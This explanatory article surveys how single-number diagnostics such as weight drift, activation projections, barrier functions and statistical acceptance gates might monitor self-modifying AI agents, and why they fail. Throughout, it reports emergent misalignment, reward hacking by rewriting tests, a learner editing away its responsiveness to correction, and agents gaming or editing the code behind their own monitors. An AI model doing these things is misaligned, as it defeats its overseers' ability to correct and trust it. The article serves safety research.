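# Monitoring the internal state of an autonomous learning system with single numbers, and the limits of those numbers as safety signals

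## What is a scalar diagnostic, and what would make it a safety signal?

An autonomous learning system is an AI system that keeps learning from its own activity, or edits its own weights, memory or code, after deployment. Such a system can change faster than people can test it. One proposed safeguard is to compute a few numbers from inside the system, track them over time, and stop or review the system when one crosses a threshold. Each of these numbers is a scalar diagnostic ("scalar" means a single number rather than a list), and its value at one moment is a reading. A reading becomes a safety signal once someone uses it to decide whether the system may continue, must stop or needs testing. This requires no change in the number itself, which is part of the difficulty, because people can set a threshold on any number.

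Most of the research concerns large language models and agents. A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. An agent is a program that lets such a model use tools and act over many steps.

### A state and its updates

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, write the state of an agent at step $t$ as four parts:

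$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\Theta_t, \mathcal{M}_t, \mathcal{T}_t, \mathcal{W}_t)$$

$\Theta_t$ is the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the agent's memory, $\mathcal{T}_t$ its tools and skills, and $\mathcal{W}_t$ its workflow, the rules for which steps it takes and which other agents it brings in. The agent works on a task and gets feedback. It uses the record of what happened to generate candidate changes, selects one (or none), and commits it, which gives $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$. A self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own weights, memory, tools, code or learning rule.

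Chen and colleagues follow one sentence through such a system, "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more". On a web page, it is a stranger's claim. Once the agent saves it to memory, it becomes a preference that will still apply next month. In a skill it is a decision rule, in the workflow it can affect many later tasks, and in a template for tool calls it can spend the user's money. If a developer then finetunes the model (trains it further on a small extra dataset) on records of those purchases, the preference also enters the weights, where nobody can read it as a sentence. The weights don't change until that last step, so a diagnostic that measured only how far they had moved would read zero until then, even though the agent's behaviour had already changed.

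The procedure that produces the updates can also change. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, compare three versions of a coding agent that has been submitting untested patches. The first adds an instruction to its prompt to run the tests first. The second changes the rule it uses to pick examples for its next round of training. The third rewrites the procedure that generates such rules, so that it searches over several candidates instead of adjusting one. This last edit may not visibly affect current patches, but it shapes every later round of learning.

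### Why people look beyond behaviour

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that a behavioral test certifies a changing system only as it was when tested. The paper describes a hypothetical learner that takes in both task reward and human correction, and gradually edits its own update rule until correction has almost no weight. It stays competent and may even improve, so ordinary tests reveal no problem, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. The blog post *early warning signals for capabilities during training* gives a more everyday hypothetical, a hospital triage assistant that keeps learning through flu season and gradually becomes too quick to identify respiratory illness. Its overall accuracy stays high because most patients do have respiratory illness, but it becomes more likely to miss the rare cardiac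 case.

One of two failures that come up constantly in this literature is emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned models to write insecure code and found harmful behaviour unrelated to coding. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026), the finetuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. Someone who tested only the model's code would have missed the misaligned answers.

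Reward hacking is scoring well on a training objective without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. The standard example is a coding agent that rewrites failing tests so that they pass. Reward hacking matters especially for a system that judges its own updates. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that the scores such systems use to accept changes can rise while the externally checked correctness of their work falls.

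Running a full set of behavioural tests after every change takes a lot of time and compute, and a test can only find problems its designers thought to look for. A number that takes almost no compute is attractive because people can check it after every change, and if it is measured inside the system, it might also reveal problems the test designers didn't anticipate.

### Four places to take a number from

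A scalar diagnostic is a function $f$ that takes a system's state and returns one number. Many diagnostics also need other information. Drift, for instance, is how far a quantity has moved from its value in a reference version of the system, so somebody has to choose the reference. It is usually a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training.

The simplest candidates come from the weights. The size of an update is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the weights before and after training. *Watch the Weights* (2025) breaks the difference between a finetuned model's weights and its base model's into its main components, on the theory that these correspond to what the finetuning taught. Other weight diagnostics need no reference model. The tool WeightWatcher fits an exponent, $\alpha$, to the tail of the distribution of a layer's eigenvalues (the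 strengths of its main patterns). *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) treats a value below about 2 as a warning that the layer has overfitted its training data and a value above about 6 as a warning that it has learned too little. These thresholds concern how well a network generalises, not whether it is safe. Even for generalisation, the lower threshold is hard to interpret, because OpenAI's open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters have an unusually large number of layers below 2. Either those models overfit more than their users notice, or the threshold means something different in large networks than in small ones.

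Other numbers describe the learning dynamics, or how training is going. The loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and the gradient norm measures how strongly the current data push on the weights. Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, record the losses on a fixed set of examples over a window of training steps and compute one number that grows when many of those losses rise and fall together. The blog post on early warnings compares this to watching a crowd in a plaza from above. People move independently until a street performer starts, and then some of them begin to move the same way.

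Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes an input, so unlike weights, they depend on the input. In a layer with only two units (real layers have thousands), the activations on some prompt might be $(3, 1)$. A direction is a vector, with one entry per unit, that researchers associate with a concept. The direction for harmlessness might be $(0.6, 0.8)$. Projecting the activations onto this direction means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives a reading of $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$. If the same prompt produces $(1, 1)$ at a later checkpoint, the reading falls to 1.4, a drift of $-1.2$.

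Researchers usually find a direction by comparing contrasting prompts. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same 30 questions under each of ten system prompts. Five of the prompts told it, for example, to be safe and responsible, and the other five told it that it had no safety constraints. The researchers averaged the 150 activations from each set, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one. A probe is a small classifier that extracts the same kind of information. Researchers train it on activations with known labels, such as activations from true and false statements, and it typically outputs a score between 0 and 1.

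Finally, some indices come from a system's outputs. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, define a Goal Drift Index that compares a model's answers across rounds of self-improvement. Change in meaning has a weight of 0.38, change in statistical distribution 0.29, change in structure 0.21 and change in vocabulary 0.12. This is a single number and people can put a threshold on it, but it does not read internal state at all. Anything that leaves the answers alone, like the fading response to correction that Wang and colleagues worry about, leaves the index alone too. (The border is not perfectly clean. Loss also depends on the model's predictions, although it enters here as a record of the learning process.)

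### How to score a number

The false negative rate of a diagnostic with a threshold is the share of dangerous cases it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of safe cases it flags. Nghiem and colleagues called a checkpoint dangerous when more than 6% of the model's coherent answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. Of their 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous and 251 were safe. A monitor that used only the training loss missed 102 of the dangerous checkpoints, a false negative rate of 47.0%, and flagged 40 of the safe ones, a false positive rate of 15.9%.

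Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so researchers also want a score that does not depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen safe one. Say two dangerous checkpoints have readings of 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The dangerous checkpoint has the higher reading in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance alone would give 0.5. The training-loss monitor scored 0.763, well above chance, but it still missed nearly half of the cases it was meant to detect.

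AUROC also doesn't show whether a threshold still works. Adding 10 to all five readings leaves AUROC at 0.83, but a threshold of 0.35 that worked tolerably before now flags everything. A diagnostic therefore needs calibration, which means fitting it and its threshold on cases whose true outcome is known. The post *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate on a test that catches 60% of faults is very different from the same rate on a test that catches 99%. It proposes planting known faults in models and counting how many the test finds. For a system that keeps changing, we also need to know how long a calibration on an earlier version stays valid.

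### Alarm, gate, training term

How good a diagnostic has to be depends on what people do with it, and the least demanding use is as an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues propose their monitor as a "canary" whose warnings trigger proper behavioural tests. A false positive then leads to one unnecessary round of testing. A false negative is worse, but people can keep some scheduled tests as a backstop. The reading only has to be higher in dangerous cases often enough to justify the effort of monitoring.

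A gate is a rule that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification based on a reading, possibly without human review. The threshold has to be right as well as the ranking, including for kinds of change that were not in the calibration data. The chance of missing at least one dangerous change also grows with the number proposed. If a gate misses 2% of dangerous changes and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty gets through is about 64%.

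The most demanding use puts the number into the training objective, so that training pushes it down. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) does this by penalizing the displacement of activations. The number then has to keep tracking safety while training favors any change that lowers it.

The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses invented numbers to show how training against a test differs from using it as a gate. Suppose 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned AI, one that pursues what its developers intend, and a test classifies both aligned and misaligned models correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. Developers who discard every model that fails and start again therefore end up with an aligned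 model half the time. Suppose instead that they train against the test, and that every misaligned model that fails has a similar misaligned model that passes. Training can then produce the similar model instead, so the chance of alignment probably stays near 10%.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule. The 10% is a judgement about the path that training would take, as the post concedes. The post also concedes that a gate helps little when few methods work. If only 1% of methods produce aligned models, and those models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding the failures raises the chance of an aligned model to only about 2%. Developers also rarely restart at random. They try something similar to the attempts that scored well, so the gate acts partly like a training term.

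### Two objections

One objection to this approach is that a single number is uninformative. In the two-unit example, activations of $(3, 1)$ and $(7, -2)$ both project to 2.6, so the layer could move a long way from one to the other without changing the reading. Similarly, Nghiem and colleagues found two finetuning runs of Meta's LLaMA model with the same reading, about 0.49, on the main axis of drift, although one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Defenders can reply that a reading only has to go up often enough when something is wrong, even if it can't identify the state of the system, just as a thermometer is useful without identifying a disease. Experiments must test whether the reading does go up often enough.

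The other objection is that the number can be gamed. Optimisation pressure, meaning any training or selection that favours versions with a better reading, is enough to cause this, even if the system isn't scheming against its overseers. A gate also exerts some of this pressure, because only the changes that pass survive. In the experiments with the displacement penalty, training a 3-billion-parameter model drove the penalised displacement to near zero, but safety did not recover because the displacement had moved into layers outside the penalty.

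The two objections imply different failures. If readings are uninformative, they should perform badly even on systems that nobody has trained or selected to look good. If readings can be gamed, they may perform very well on those systems but fail once people start to rely on them.

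## When can one number guarantee that a changing system stays safe?

Engineers who control robots can sometimes guarantee safety with a single number. They use a barrier function, which is a function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is zero or positive only in safe states. Let $x_k$ be the state after $k$ updates. In the form that *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses, every update has to satisfy

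$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-g)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < g \le 1.$$

A system that starts with $h(x_0) \ge 0$ and always meets this condition never leaves the safe set. If $h(x_k) \ge 0$, then $(1-g)h(x_k) \ge 0$, so the condition ensures that $h(x_{k+1}) \ge 0$. Applying the condition repeatedly from $x_0$ gives $h(x_k) \ge (1-g)^k h(x_0) \ge 0$ for every $k$.

Suppose a diagnostic gives a reading $m$, states with $m$ above 1 are unsafe and all others are safe, and engineers choose $h = 1 - m$ and $g = 0.5$. The condition then requires $h$ after each update to be at least half its previous value. At $m = 0.2$, $h$ is 0.8, so after the next update $h$ must be at least 0.4 and the reading can be at most 0.6. If the reading rises to its limit each time, the next limits are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The reading can keep approaching 1 but never pass it. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) proves that a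 system that starts in an unsafe state converges to the safe set under the same condition. From $h = -0.4$, for example, the next value must be at least $-0.2$, and the one after that at least $-0.1$.

With $g = 1$, the condition becomes $h(x_{k+1}) \ge 0$, which is an ordinary threshold at $m = 1$. So a barrier condition keeps the system inside the safe set no more reliably than a threshold checked at every update. A smaller $g$ gives people more time to respond. With $g = 0.1$, the reading could rise from 0.2 to at most 0.28 in one update, so people could investigate long before it got near 1. Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, conjectures that gradual change makes it easier to preserve any fixed property of a system that rewrites itself. This is plausible, but the system may change a lot even when $m$ changes only a little.

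The proof fails when $g$ is above 1. With $g = 1.5$, for example, $h$ could fall from 0.8 to $-0.4$ in one update. An update can jump over the boundary, which a continuously moving robot would have to cross on its way out. For this reason, *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) requires the permitted fall in $h$ to be smaller than $h$ itself.

Satisfying the inequality is easier for a gate on self-modification than for a robot's controller, because the gate can always reject the proposed update and leave $h$ where it was. The controller must find an action that satisfies the inequality, and there may not be one, as when a car is already too close to a wall to stop in time. Predicting the next state is harder for the gate. The controller can use equations of motion, but nobody has equations like that for finetuning a language model, so the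 gate would have to apply each update to a copy and measure the result.

### What the proof leaves to the number

Now suppose that one state with $m = 0.3$ is unsafe, perhaps because the agent in that state deletes its own logs. An update that takes the system into that state from one with $m = 0.2$ passes easily. Every inequality still holds and the proof contains no error, but it establishes only that $m$ stays at or below 1. It guaranteed safety only under the assumption that no unsafe state had a reading that low, and that assumption is now false.

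Many different internal states can produce the same number. If $m$ is the projection of a layer's activations onto a direction, and the layer has 4,096 units, then fixing $m$ leaves 4,095 dimensions in which the activations can vary. No continuous formula avoids this, because a continuous function from two or more dimensions to one always gives some different states the same value.

States can share a reading without harm if they are all safe or all unsafe. A boiler's pressure gauge gives the same reading for countless arrangements of steam molecules, and engineers trust it because pressure is what bursts boilers. The proof requires a threshold $c$ such that every unsafe state the system can reach has a reading $m > c$. Safe states above $c$ only cause false positives. Activation drift has no law like the one that connects pressure to bursting, and the two LLaMA runs with equal drift had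 very different rates of misaligned answers, so drift on that axis can't separate safe states from unsafe ones.

An approximate link can be enough if someone can bound its error. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) covers barrier functions of a compressed description of the state. Suppose that predictions made from the compressed description are off by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and that $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of that error. Then $h$ can fall below zero, but no lower than $-L\varepsilon/g$. In the running example, with $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the floor is $-0.1$, so the guarantee still holds if all states with $m$ up to 1.1 are safe. However, the bound on $\varepsilon$ must hold everywhere in the region, which a low average error on test prompts doesn't establish.

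Separation also requires that someone can specify which states are unsafe. For a robot arm, these are the positions in which it hits something. For a language model, people have lists of known harms and a set of test questions, and a proof about the listed harms doesn't cover the others. Bukatin's first reason for not relying on proofs alone is that a formal description may not match reality.

The proof also requires the inequality to hold at every update, so one unchecked update is enough to break it. These updates include changes to memory, tools and workflow, which can alter an agent's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Running the same check each time is not enough either, because an update can invalidate the check. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that revises its reset routine, the procedure that returns it to a safe starting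 position between practice attempts. If the revised routine no longer does that, any safety argument that relies on a safe start fails.

Finally, the system must not be able to alter the measurement. An agent that can edit the code that computes $m$ can satisfy the inequality by making the code return 0.2. It may find that edit just by trying to make its updates pass, without intending to deceive anyone. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that approval of changes to evaluators or update procedures stay with an authority that the proposed update can't modify or replace. This protects the code and the threshold, but the meaning of the reading can still change, because $m$ is computed from the system's activations, which change with every round of training.

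### A case where the conditions hold

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, constructs a gate that meets the conditions with one of the crudest diagnostics, the size of an update. It starts from a robot controller with parameters $\theta_0$ that somebody has verified on a fixed list of scenarios. In all of them the robot stays at least a distance $s$ from every obstacle. Suppose also that changing the parameters by some distance moves the robot's path by at most $L$ times that distance ($L$ is a Lipschitz constant). The gate accepts new parameters $\theta$ only if

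$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < \frac{s}{L}.$$

The path then shifts by less than $L \times s/L = s$, so the robot can't reach an obstacle. If the margin $s$ is 2 metres and $L$ is 4 metres per unit, the gate accepts any controller less than 0.5 units from $\theta_0$. Many different controllers share each reading, but all those below the threshold are safe. The guarantee depends on $L$, because it limits how far the robot's path can shift for a given change in the weights.

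In exchange for certainty, the gate rejects many safe updates. It accepts only versions inside a ball around one verified version, so a system that keeps improving eventually reaches the edge, and somebody then has to verify a new reference version. If an update changes each of $d$ parameters by a random amount of typical size $\sigma$, its total length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so a fixed radius allows smaller typical changes as $d$ grows. Scrivens tried the gate on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, with 147,456 trainable parameters and a radius of 2.53. Since $\sqrt{147{,}456} = 384$, a typical parameter could change by only about 0.007.

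The GPT-2 test also shows that the guarantee is weaker outside robotics. "Safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after finetuning. All 50 random changes inside the ball met this standard, but a model can predict text well and still give harmful advice. Scrivens estimated $L$ from 100 random directions, multiplied it by five for safety to get 0.168, and states that the guarantee depends on that estimate. There is some reason to doubt it. With a margin of 16.31, the formula allows a radius of about 97; the ball's radius of 2.53 comes from a separate cap at half the length of the parameter vector. Eight of 100 random changes outside the ball broke the perplexity limit. Unless all eight were more than 97 units away, 0.168 is too low to be a true bound. For smaller sets of parameters, up to 17,408, Scrivens derives $L$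 analytically, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an estimate.

### Bounded capacity keeps a system able to learn

Wang, Dorchen and Jin, who described the learner that gradually stops responding to correction, have also proved a guarantee about a different number. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines when a system that modifies itself can still learn reliably from limited data. The answer depends on capacity, meaning how flexible a family of possible prediction rules is.

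The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that the family can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if $x$ is at least $k$" can label a single point either yes or no, depending on $k$. No such rule can label the smaller of two points yes and the larger no, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules that use the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable have a VC dimension of $d + 1$.

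A family of rules is learnable in the distribution-free sense if, for any required accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough whatever distribution the data come from. The theorem is that the system preserves distribution-free learnability if and only if the set of all rules in all the families it could reach through self-modification has a finite VC dimension.

The proof has two halves. If the collection has VC dimension $K$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ random examples, the error of every rule in it on those examples is within about

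$$c\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its true error, where $c$ is a constant. This holds for all the rules at once, so it doesn't matter which of them the system ends up with. For the other half, suppose the VC dimension is infinite. Then for any $k$, however large, there are $k$ points that the collection can label in every possible way. If the data come from those points and the learner has seen only half of them, any labelling of the rest is still possible, and the learner can only guess. The number of examples it needs grows with $k$, so no fixed number is always enough.

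Measuring a system's current capacity can't supply the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the whole set of rules the system could reach. A family that contains a single rule has a VC dimension of 0. A system that keeps swapping one single-rule family for another would therefore show a capacity of 0 at every step, even if the rules it could reach included every rule there is. In an earlier version of the paper, the theorem limited the capacity of each reachable family separately. The current version limits the capacity of their union, and Wang and colleagues now state that a bound on each family alone isn't sufficient.

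Ordinary self-improvement can break the bound. In the paper's example, a learner uses polynomials and raises the degree by one whenever this increases its own utility score. If the score keeps rewarding a closer fit to the data already collected, each step looks like an improvement while the capacity grows without limit. The paper's earlier version included a simulation of this with 150 training examples. One policy accepted higher degrees as long as training loss didn't rise, and ended with a test error of 0.409. Another also required a clear improvement on separate validation data and capped the capacity. It ended at 0.350, about the lowest error any rule could achieve, because the researchers had flipped 35% of the labels at random.

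The cap may not have contributed to the good result. The settings allowed a capacity of up to 31 and a degree of up to 30. If capacity is degree plus one, as it is with one variable, the cap never rejected anything and every rejection came from the validation test.

The earlier version addresses a broader objection from practitioners. Large neural networks routinely have far more capacity than the theory would permit for their data, yet they generalise well, so a system that loses a guarantee covering every distribution may still perform well on the one it faces. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk accumulates over hundreds of self-modifications. That may be right, but a simulation with polynomials is weak evidence for it.

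Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't address harm. Predicting which customers will fall for a scam may be learnable, and a low-capacity rule may be enough to do it. Finetuning that keeps a network's architecture the same doesn't change the set of functions the network can represent, so its measured capacity would stay constant through the kind of finetuning on insecure code that produced emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues don't claim that bounded capacity prevents harm. In their later position paper, they require a safe self-modifying agent both to behave acceptably now and to remain correctable, and bounded capacity concerns only the second requirement. The theorem also assumes that examples arrive independently from a fixed distribution, but an agent that acts on the world changes the data it will see next.

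### Rice's theorem

In principle, a perfect diagnostic always exists. Let $h$ be 1 in every safe state and $-1$ in every unsafe one. But $h$ is difficult to compute, and a theorem published by the mathematician Henry Rice in 1953 limits what anyone can compute about the behaviour of programs.

The theorem concerns properties that depend only on a program's inputs and outputs, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover structural properties, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states. The size of a weight update is also structural in this sense, which is part of why it is easy to compute.

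To see why the theorem holds, suppose we had a checker that could always decide whether a program ever performs a forbidden action. For any program $M$, we could write a new program that simulates $M$ without carrying out its actions, then performs the forbidden action if $M$ finishes. The new program is safe exactly when $M$ runs forever, so the checker would tell us whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no procedure can solve, so the checker cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the same kind of reduction to a judge that must decide whether arbitrary AI models are aligned.

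*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. No counterexample exists below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program would pass any test that people could actually run. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, but infinitely many similar programs would remain unresolved.

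Monitoring a program will eventually detect any forbidden action it takes, but can't prove that it will never take one. For a rule like "every request eventually gets an answer", monitoring can't establish a violation either, because the answer may still come. The requirement that a system keep responding to correction looks more like this second kind of rule.

No computable number with a fixed threshold can therefore sort all programs correctly into safe and unsafe. A barrier function doesn't have to, because it may count safe programs as unsafe. But if the system can turn itself into any program, a computable number that puts every unsafe program above the threshold must also put some safe ones there.

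Undecidability means that no single method can answer every question in an infinite set, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions against reading the theorem as a claim about every particular case. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is safe on all inputs, and anyone can verify it. The theorem therefore doesn't support the conclusion in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full range of inputs. Scrivens's gate can certify a whole ball of robot controllers on its list of scenarios because it never has to deal with arbitrary programs.

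Real computers are finite, so the question is decidable, but most of the difficulty remains. If a program may run for only $T$ steps, a checker can run it for $T$ steps and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must run for close to $T$ steps on some programs and use at least roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. A diagnostic that uses much less time or memory than the system it monitors therefore can't be right about every program of that size. These limits describe the worst case. The problem seldom arose in Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs; it came instead from programs built to defeat the checker.

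A checker can avoid these limits if it doesn't have to decide every case. It can approve only what it can prove safe and reject or postpone the rest, as Scrivens's gate does. (Statistical acceptance tests make a different compromise by tolerating a small rate of error.) A checker that requires proof will never approve some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program for any checker of this kind. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Any such proof would therefore make the program unsafe, so a checker that never approves unsafe programs can't accept one. The search never ends, and the program never performs the forbidden action.

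## Which proposals let a number decide whether a self-modification is accepted?

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite its own code only after finding a formal proof that the rewrite is more useful than carrying on as before, which includes searching for other rewrites. The proof can involve probabilities, so uncertainty about the world doesn't rule it out. But as Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, the mathematical model and the proof are hard to get in practice for something as complicated as a neural network in training. People can instead run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare their scores, so later proposals replace the proof with a number.

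### A certificate and an error budget

Like Schmidhuber, Wu and colleagues require evidence before each change, but they accept statistical evidence. Developers choose a source of test items and a way to score each result from 0 to 1, and a version's utility is its average score on those items. The gate may replace the current version with a candidate only if the data show, with a small chance of error, that the candidate's utility is higher.

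One form of the test works like a series of bets. Let $X_i$ be the candidate's score on the $i$-th freshly drawn item minus the current version's score. After $n$ items the gate computes

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 + \lambda X_i).$$

$E_n$ is the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and, before each item, bets a fraction $\lambda$ of the current fortune on the candidate. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the fortune is multiplied by 1.2 when only the candidate gets the item right and by 0.8 when only the current version does. If the candidate is no better on average, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the chance that the fortune ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The gate therefore accepts the candidate if $E_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is the certificate. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the fortune has to reach 20, which takes 17 wins in a row with $\lambda = 0.2$.

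A 5% chance of error per test is too much for a system that keeps proposing changes, since the chance of at least one error grows with every test. Wu and colleagues instead fix a total error budget $\delta$ for the system's whole life and give each test a share of it. In their original schedule, the $k$-th test gets

$$\alpha_k = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the shares add up to $\delta$ even if the tests never end. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test gets 0.0304, the second 0.0076 and the tenth 0.0003. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve utility is at most 5%. The tests don't have to be independent, but each needs fresh random draws made after the candidate is final. Failed tests use up their share too. The candidate must not be able to alter the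 evaluator, its access to the test data or the record of the budget.

The budget makes it only a little harder for a large improvement to be accepted. The fortune must reach about 33 on the first test and 3,290 on the tenth, but because it grows by multiplication, 20 straight wins are enough for the first test and 45 for the tenth. The budget affects small improvements much more. Wu and colleagues calculated that, at $\alpha = 0.05$ and with at most 512 items, the gate would accept a candidate with an average gain of 0.10 per item 28.7% of the time. On the tenth test, under a slightly different schedule, the rate was 4.6%, and no statistical test with the same error limit and number of items could have exceeded 14.6%.

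Simulations of the Statistical Gödel Machine give mixed evidence for its lifetime budget. In one, a program chose how many intervals to use when approximating 36 integrals, and its score was the share it solved to within 0.001. A gate that accepted any change that did better on eight sampled items made at least one bad acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none and had a final score of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the simpler gate, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5% test of each change, with no lifetime budget, also made no bad acceptances and used slightly fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

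The budget did make a difference in a second simulation, where many proposals had no effect. In 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, plain tests accepted at least one change that brought no improvement, and the budget reduced this to 0.15% to 0.20%. Almost all the errors it prevented involved changes that neither helped nor harmed. Where the largest possible gain was 0.10, the budget also reduced the number of useful changes accepted per run from about 1.3 to 0.3.

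One run used a real neural network, an image classifier. In each of two rounds, the researchers trained three copies of the current version at different learning rates and submitted the best. On 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images, only the first candidate was right 3,941 times and only its parent was right 954 times, so the gate accepted the candidate. For the second candidate, trained from the first, the counts were 401 and 405, and the gate rejected it. On 12,804 images not used in either decision, the accepted version scored 77.35%, up from 65.36%. The run shows that the procedure can be carried out, but two decisions are too few to show how often it would go wrong over hundreds. Wu and colleagues no longer count two earlier results, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and a simulated lunar lander, as certified improvements. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the average gain was 2.35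 percentage points, but a lower bound on the gain was about $-80$.

They also prove that a gate of this kind eventually stops accepting changes if the evidence from any one test has a fixed maximum strength. Such a gate has no sharp boundary like the ball of permitted controllers in Scrivens's gate, and the proof gives no useful estimate of when the gate would accept its last change.

### The same gate on language-model agents

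*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tests the Statistical Gödel Machine on agents that edit their own prompts, memory and workflow while the underlying model stays fixed. The tests used three reading comprehension and programming benchmarks and two language models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination, or 900 rounds per gate. One variant of the machine accepted no updates, and the other accepted three. With only 200 validation examples, few improvements could produce enough evidence to pass a threshold that gets stricter with each test.

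A greedy gate accepted any update that scored higher on the validation examples. On average, 45.59% of the updates it accepted brought no improvement on 300 separate test examples.

Gao and colleagues propose a gate called TRUST with a weaker guarantee. It controls the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine controls the chance of accepting even one. TRUST also becomes more lenient as it accepts more updates, because one mistake is a smaller share of ten acceptances than of one. With a budget of 0.30 divided equally over 30 rounds, the first test gets $\alpha = 0.01$. If the gate accepts that update, the next test gets 0.02, so the fortune must reach 50 instead of 100. A language model reads each proposal and allocates more of the budget to those it judges promising. Its misjudgements can waste budget but don't invalidate the bound.

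Only 2.78% of the updates TRUST accepted failed to improve the agent, which is far better than its guarantee. In the experiments, the theorem allowed an average of 30% of accepted updates to be "unacceptably bad", meaning a loss of at least 10 percentage points. The theorem also needs a correction for reusing the same validation examples, and Gao and colleagues have no way to determine the size of that correction from data.

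The greedy gate did surprisingly well, with its agents gaining 23.6 points on average over the six combinations, compared with 24.8 for TRUST's. The greedy agents had larger setbacks (a worst fall of about 5 points on average, compared with 0.05 for TRUST's), but later updates mostly made up for them. This is a reasonable defence of a careless gate when the only risk is a lower benchmark score, but not when an update could leak a user's passwords, because no later update can undo that.

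All these gates depend on the assumption that the proposer of the updates isn't looking for weaknesses in the test. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, extends the error budget to an agent that proposes its own edits, and warns that such an agent may exploit any remaining chance of error. The statistical parts have proofs, but Sengupta does not prove that they are safe when combined with such an agent. The gate may also reject every change indefinitely.

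### Certifying the wrong thing

The certificate covers only the chosen score. Suppose an update raises an agent's success rate from 70% to 75%, but also makes it delete the user's files in one task out of 10,000. If the score counts a deletion as an ordinary failure, the deletions are part of the remaining 25%, and the gate correctly certifies an improvement. Wu and colleagues state that their result doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses and can't repair a badly chosen objective.

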